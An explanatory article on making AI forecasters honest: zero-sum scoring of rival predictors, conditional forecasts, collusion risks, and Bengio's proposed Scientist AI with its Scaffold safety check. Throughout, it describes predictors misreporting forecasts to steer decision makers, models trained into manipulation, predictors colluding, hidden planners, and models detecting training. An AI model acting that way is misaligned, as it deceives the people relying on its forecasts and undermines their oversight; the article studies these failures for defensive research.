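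A decision maker willing to put a value on outcomes needs only one predictor. Boeken and colleagues reward the forecaster with the value of the result plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the two-action example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, so the actions differ by 0.25 on average. A bonus of 0.2 × (1 + Brier score) can vary by at most 0.2, which is too little to make the worse action attractive. The forecaster expects a total reward of 0.65 from the first action and 0.41 from the second, and it forecasts the chosen action honestly. To keep the bonus below the gap between the best actions, the designer has to know roughly how large that gap is in advance.

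The same group also found that a lone forecaster may lie even about the action that the decision maker takes. Boeken (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, considers a decision maker that takes the less predictable action after almost any accurate report. An honest report of 50% and 25% scores −0.25. A report of 40% for both leads to the more predictable action, where the true chance is 25%, and scores −0.21. The same lie would lose 0.0225 against an honest rival under zero-sum scoring.

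### Forecasts for the rejected actions

The guarantee of strict honesty covers only the action the decision maker takes. A predictor gains nothing by lying about a rejected action, but it usually loses nothing either.

The rival limits how large such a lie can be. Suppose A puts the second action's chance far below the true 25%. B could report just over 50% for that action, so that the decision maker takes it, and would win if A's forecast were even worse than B's. Under the log score, B would win this way against any forecast by A below about 8%. Under the Brier score, B would not win even if A forecast 0%, because 0% is closer to 25% than B's forecast is.

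A decision maker that wants honest forecasts for more than one action can choose its action partly at random. Chen and colleagues' method requires giving every action a positive probability, including disastrous ones. With zero-sum scoring, the decision maker can restrict the draw to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. A central bank might draw between loans of $1 billion and $2 billion, with no chance of lending nothing. Under mild conditions on how the draw responds to the forecasts, both predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about both loans, and the bank gives each loan the same probability it would with full information.

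The bank also doesn't have to divide the score by the probability of the loan, so it doesn't need to know that probability exactly. But the incentive is weak for rare actions. If the bank makes a loan once in a thousand decisions, a ten-point misreport about it worsens the Brier score by 0.00001 on average.

Hudson thinks such forecasts could help train other AI systems. A developer might want to reward a system for proposing good actions but be able to try only one of them, and so have to judge the rest by their predicted results. If the predictions favoured predictable actions, the developer would train the system to propose those.

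Another of Hudson's rules makes honesty strictly best for every action without randomness. If the predictors disagree about any actions, the decision maker takes one of those, and otherwise it takes the best action. A lie about any action can therefore be tested. But real predictors disagree slightly about almost everything, so this decision maker could take an arbitrary action.

### One forecast that the public reads

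Zero-sum scoring can also help when nobody asks for separate forecasts for each action. For the second bank in the earlier example, a published forecast of r makes the chance of a run 0.3 + 0.5r. The only accurate forecast is 60%, but a lone AI scored best by reporting 100%. If the public instead follows the average of two reports, and A reports 100% while B reports 60%, the average is 80% and the chance of a run is 70%.

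| | Report | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| B | 60% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |

A's score is 0.08 worse than B's. The loss from unpredictability is the same for both, so subtracting one score from the other removes it and leaves only the difference in accuracy.

In general, let α be the strength of the influence, meaning that each extra point in the average raises the chance by α points. Let p be the accurate forecast, and suppose A reports p + d against an honest rival. The chance becomes p + αd/2, so A's report is off by (1−α/2)d and B's by αd/2. A's payment is

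(αd/2)² − (1−α/2)²d² = −(1−α)d².

With α = 0.5 and d = 0.4, this is −0.08. The rival doesn't even have to be honest. If the reports are a and b, A's payment works out as

(1−α)[(b−p)² − (a−p)²],

so A does best by reporting p whatever B says.

This holds only if α is below 1. The penalty for lying shrinks as α approaches 1, and if α is above 1, each predictor gains by moving away from the accurate forecast. If a higher forecast makes a run less likely, α is negative and the penalty is larger than in the ordinary case.

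In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson analyses a different arrangement, which also works when the influence is stronger. One predictor, named in advance, publishes its forecast r. Its rival sees r and secretly reports f(r), the chance that results from publishing r. Under the Brier score, the public predictor loses to its rival by (r − f(r))² on average. This loss is zero only at a fixed point, where r = f(r). At the second bank, publishing 100% would make the chance 80%, so the public predictor would lose by 0.04 to a rival that forecasts 80%. Boeken and colleagues need at least two outcomes from the same forecast to measure inaccuracy alone. Hudson's method uses an informed rival instead of the second outcome, so it can be used for a single bank run.

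Neither predictor would have an incentive to prefer one fixed point over another. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, the public predictor could still publish 90%, and the bank would probably fail. Hudson calls scoring two predictors against each other a second-best solution and prefers conditional forecasts, which let the decision maker choose the better result.

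### Retraining a model that had learned to manipulate

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose actions with better forecasts more often but gave every action some chance.

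The models learned to forecast under the log score. Ordinary training ignores a forecast's effect on the outcome, so Hudson included its effect on the decision maker's choice. This rewarded the models for manipulation from the start. Some models trained this way alone, while others trained with one of two versions of a zero-sum score.

- In the exact version, the model competed against a copy that made identical forecasts.
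- In the dropout version, the model made two slightly different forecasts, each with random parts of its network switched off, and these competed against each other.

The models trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The decline reinforced itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast. Both zero-sum versions kept improving in accuracy across all the actions, and the decision maker got better results.

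In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop. Hudson tested the two zero-sum versions and a third approach that removed the reward for influence, which is like training on historical data.

The exact version worked about as well as removing the reward. Two identical forecasts get the same score whichever action is taken, so neither predictor can gain by making an action more or less likely, and only the incentive for accuracy remains. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward but not over the exact version. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker takes that action, which can bring neglected actions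 back into use.

The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors, or let the decision maker choose only among the better half of the actions. But the models were tiny, and the competing forecasts always came from the same model, so large differences in knowledge never arose. The experiments show that the incentive works on models that follow it, but not whether a capable language model would follow it. Hudson doubts that larger experiments on today's models would reveal much about more goal-directed ones.

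### Older scores with the same formula

The formula comes from research on paying forecasters. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed paying each forecaster according to the difference between its score and the average score of the others. They wanted to reward better forecasters within a fixed budget, for uses such as surveys and betting among several people. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* points out that the organiser can set the total payment to zero. The Peer score on Metaculus has the same form. Hudson shows that the formula also removes the incentive to influence a decision.

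The reward has to depend on the size of the gap between the two predictors' scores. A prize for simply finishing ahead would encourage exaggeration. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds the same effect for forecasters who care about beating a rival.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) examines the market scoring rules behind decision markets. These rules pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the market starts at 50%, one trader moves it to 60%, another moves it to 80%, and the event happens. Under the log score, the first trader earns ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and the second earns ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29. The total, 0.47, is the difference between the scores of 80% and 50%. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people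 trade.

Unlike Hudson's predictors, these traders share an outside payment whose size depends on how wrong the starting forecast was. That payment gave the trader in the two-developer example a reason to mislead the manager. Hudson's rule removes this reason by comparing each predictor with a rival that has the same knowledge.

### When one predictor knows more

The assumption of shared knowledge is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose A knows the true chances of success are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second, but B knows nothing and reports 50% for both. The decision maker averages the forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 50% and 37.5%, so the decision maker takes the first action and A ties with B. If A reports 20% for the first action, its average falls to 35% and the decision maker takes the second. A then outscores B by 0.131 in expectation, because only A knew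 that the second action usually fails. A therefore has an incentive to manipulate the decision again, this time towards actions its rival knows less about.

Even two well-informed predictors have a reason not to report what they believe if they have different evidence. A forecast about an action is scored only if the decision maker takes that action, and the choice reveals something about the other predictor's forecast. Each predictor therefore scores best by forecasting what will happen given that the decision maker saw both reports and chose that action. Hudson looked for a rule that would handle private information and now doubts that one exists. One conjecture is that predictors who repeatedly publish forecasts will come to share their information, but they might mislead each other in early rounds to score better later.

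Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge, but for the score to reward honesty, each must also treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that thinks "whatever I report, my twin will report too" expects a score of zero for every possible report, so it has no incentive to be honest. Hudson says nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model treats its copy's forecast as fixed.

### Predictors that collude

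Paying several forecasters separately lets them profit by colluding. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, describe three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If they all report the average, 60%, their total Brier score improves by 0.14 whether or not it rains. They can divide the gain, and the questioner never learns that they disagreed.

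Zero-sum scoring removes this profit when there are two predictors, because their payments always sum to zero, but with three, two can still gain at the third's expense. If the experts who believe 40% and 90% both report 65% instead, their combined payment rises by 0.0625 regardless of the weather, and the third expert loses that amount.

Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper rule under which no group can guarantee itself a profit in this way, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) also rules out collusion that raises the group's expected total. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule would not replace Hudson's, because with three or more honest forecasters, each one's expected payment still depends on how predictable the event is, which would again give them a stake in the decision. Using just two predictors avoids the conflict.

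Making the two scores sum to zero doesn't stop the predictors from colluding for reasons other than score. If the second action serves both predictors' goals, they can both report 20% for the first, and each still scores zero. They can also report the same false number for the action taken, which would lower both their scores if the questioner scored them separately. Each predictor's only incentive to be honest is that it can gain score at the other's expense, and two copies of a model with the same goal may not respond to that incentive.

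Studies outside forecasting offer some evidence on whether language models collude. *Colosseum* (2026) reports exploratory evidence that some models working in groups collude without being prompted to. In the main test in *PROVE* (2026), training cut the rate of collusion between two agents from 65% to 1%.

### Who describes the actions

Even "lend $1 billion" leaves open the interest rate and the security that the threatened bank must provide, and the forecasts could affect both. Describing every option fully might produce millions of actions, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly halve the set instead of comparing the actions one by one. At each step, it asks what would happen if it continued the search within each half. The predictors can work out where each search would end, so their forecasts reflect the best action in each half. Ten steps are enough for 1,000 actions.

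A single step is enough if another predictor first identifies the action the decision maker will choose. The decision maker then compares that action with all the others as a group.

Forecasts can also have too many outcomes for a person to judge. Hudson notes that people struggle to compare forecasts with even about ten outcomes. One proposal is a debate in which AI systems group the outcomes into a few clusters and point out where a finer division would change the decision.

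The predictors must also have no way to act except by forecasting. A predictor that could bribe an election favourite to withdraw could first forecast a win for the other candidate, and zero-sum scoring would reward it for outscoring a rival that did not foresee the withdrawal.

Both predictors still answer a question that someone else framed. If the central bank lists three loans and never considers a public guarantee of deposits, neither predictor scores higher by suggesting one. If the only listed outcomes are "run" and "no run", neither scores higher by mentioning that the largest loan would save this bank and weaken two others.

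## Scientist AI, a proposed system that only estimates probabilities

Zero-sum scoring assumes that predictors try to earn a high score. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that doesn't try to achieve anything, including a high score. He calls the proposed system Scientist AI and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents threaten human control only if they combine intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by stating probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a formal safety argument.

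### How it would reach an answer

The 2026 design works as follows.

1. Software labels the training data. A measurement counts as a fact, but an article claiming that a bank is insolvent becomes "this newspaper wrote on this date that the bank is insolvent".
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given other statements.
3. A separate program, the Scaffold, puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers.

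The labels are meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. A language model trained to continue human text learns what a person would say about the bank, and people sometimes lie. The Predictor should instead estimate the probability that the bank is insolvent, treating the article as evidence.

The ideal answer is a Bayesian average over all the theories that could explain the data. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data. In the 2025 version, the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose one theory implies a 1% chance that a new pesticide will poison a lake, and a second implies a 40% chance. The second theory takes three more bits to write down, so its prior is an eighth as large, but it assigned the data four times the probability. The first theory therefore has twice the weight,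 and the answer is ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%.

### A single correct answer

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explicitly relied on there being only one correct answer. They warned that "multiple equally correct answers could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes". If training reached its optimum, they argued, the system could give only the correct probability and so could not choose an answer to influence the world. They added that real training would only approximate the optimum.

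The 2026 paper formally requires a training objective that is zero if every answer matches the Bayesian one and positive otherwise, so that only the Bayesian answers minimize it. The average squared gap between the Predictor's answers and the Bayesian ones would meet this requirement, but no one can calculate it. Bengio and colleagues add that this requirement alone is "not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice". Implicit agency here means the pursuit of goals that the designers never specified.

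The answer is unique only for a given prior and set of theories. In a language that states both pesticide theories equally briefly, the alarming one would have four times the weight, and the answer would be 32%. The designers therefore have some influence over the answer, even if the Predictor has none. The 2025 paper leaves open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories. The 2026 safety argument does not cover a prior or dataset that somebody has designed to cause harm.

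Some questions have no unique answer even with a fixed prior. The probability of one event given another is a ratio, which becomes zero divided by zero if the second event is impossible. Any number would then satisfy the training objective, so the 2025 design includes a safety check that rejects such questions.

Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an action, so "How likely is a bank run if the system publishes 60%?" has one answer. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, the Scaffold would still have to choose which to publish. It must use an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

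### Questions that never resolve

A scoring rule needs a known outcome to score a forecast against, but people may never find out whether, for example, a company deliberately hid a loss. Scientist AI would have to infer the answer from the evidence that answer helps to explain.

Suppose the Predictor gives a 10% chance to the claim that the company hid the loss, then reads three newspapers that report it. Each newspaper would print the story with probability 80% if it were true and 10% if it were false. The three reports raise the chance to 98% if the newspapers investigated independently, but only to 47% if two of them copied the third. The Predictor has to weigh both possibilities using its prior and any other evidence. Its ideal answer is still unique, but nobody can check the answer against an outcome, so two models could agree on every question that resolves and disagree on this one.

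The Predictor must also interpret "the company hid a loss" as people do. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the usual meaning because that meaning helps explain many articles, measurements and translations at once. They call this an assumption and suggest testing it by rewording and translating the questions.

The 2025 paper also proposes asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence on the world, citing 2023 work by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues. Most of these questions would never resolve either, and Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training may then favour an imagined world that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

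### What a small average error can hide

A Predictor that is off by two percentage points on every question has an average squared gap of 0.0004. So does one that is exactly right on 99% of questions but off by 20 points on the 1% that concern safety, so the objective scores them equally. The 2026 design therefore requires training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight. If that share were 25%, the second Predictor's average would rise to 0.01.

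The 2026 safety argument doesn't assume that training reaches the optimum. It compares Predictors at similar distances from it. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with a safety check on its answers, using it raises the chance of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any distance before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then

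chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The proof only averages over the different distances. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000.

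This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small only because the mistakes are assumed to be independent. If a single blind spot about gradual manipulation caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be one in 100.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It proposes training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those similarly far from the optimum. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but the search could not prove that claim even if it found none. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the underlying Bayesian methods only on specialised subjects, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

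### Trained on a score or pursuing one

A score can be used to train a model without becoming the model's goal. For example, a reward equal to the model's mark for correctness minus its stated probability trains it towards honest probabilities, but a system that deliberately maximised that reward would misreport them.

Rubi and Johannes describe several policies that would perform equally well in training but differ after release. Scoring forecasts of past events with a strictly proper rule doesn't reveal this difference.

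- A truthful reporter states its estimate. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would both come true once published, it has no preference between them.
- A system that maximises its expected score would publish 80%, because its expected Brier score is −0.16 for that forecast and −0.21 for the other.
- A system that maximises its total accuracy over all future forecasts would try to get people to ask it many easy questions. One that minimises its total error would try to get them to stop asking.
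- A system that cares how its past forecasts turn out could use later answers to make them come true.

They see some reason to expect truthful reporting. Both a truthful reporter and a score-maximiser must estimate the probability, but the maximiser must then work out what to report, and this extra step doesn't improve its training score. They also think it plausible that a model would by default make each forecast without considering its effect on later ones, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

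A model might also behave differently if it could detect that it was being trained. Researchers at LawZero discuss whether dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could make this detection possible.

### The replies from LawZero

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer and so have a lower prior. Ten extra bits would make its prior 1,024 times lower. Planning would also use computing power the system needs for accurate predictions. But the length penalty applies to the theories the system considers, while a hidden goal could arise in the network's own weights.

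The 2026 paper accepts that the network could contain a hidden planner. It argues that such a planner would have to either reveal itself in the written reasoning that the system uses for harder questions or make a coordinated series of errors that the training objective penalises. It admits that some of the network's knowledge may never appear in words.

Scientist AI's main safeguard is a ban on rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, developers may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. They may record what happened after a forecast, but only as data for a later training run. The ban removes a direct incentive to influence events, but it doesn't determine how a model trained on past data will behave in new situations.

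Bengio and colleagues also define neutrality between possible futures mathematically. In a simplified version of their example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. If the system publishes a forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step, that forecast becomes the true chance, so every forecast in this range is accurate and the system can choose any of them. To bring the counter to 10, it could publish 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

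The paper's neutrality condition rules this out by requiring mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of zero. If the system publishes 75% when the counter is at 5, it must publish 25% at −5, which pushes the counter away from 10. The system could still steer the counter towards zero, because that strategy is its own mirror image. The ideal Bayesian answers meet the condition, but a partly trained Predictor's answers probably won't. The paper therefore requires only that the training process treat such mirror-image cases alike, which, according to the paper, is hard to verify from the Predictor's behaviour.

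### Who asks the questions and acts on the answers

People write the Scaffold and define the harm it must avoid. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold gets two probabilities of that harm from the Predictor, one for releasing the answer and one for withholding it. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds for releasing it are higher by at least a set threshold.

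With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.02%, a log-odds increase of 0.69, but release one that raised it from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. Ten successive increases of 0.41 would take the chance from 50% to 98%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up, so designers must also check the total.

The check works only if the Predictor detects the danger. If it has no information about a hazard, it gives the same estimate whether or not the Scaffold releases the answer, so the Scaffold releases it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarises a talk in which Bengio said that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, but in a safety check, failing to mention a hazard can be as harmful as lying about it.

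The Scaffold can also check the plans of an AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The paper says that such a combined system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes safety checks as the near-term use and a capable agent built around the Predictor as a longer-term one.

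A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent without LawZero's help. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out each answer and report back what happened. Every answer could still be an honest estimate, because the user would supply the goal.
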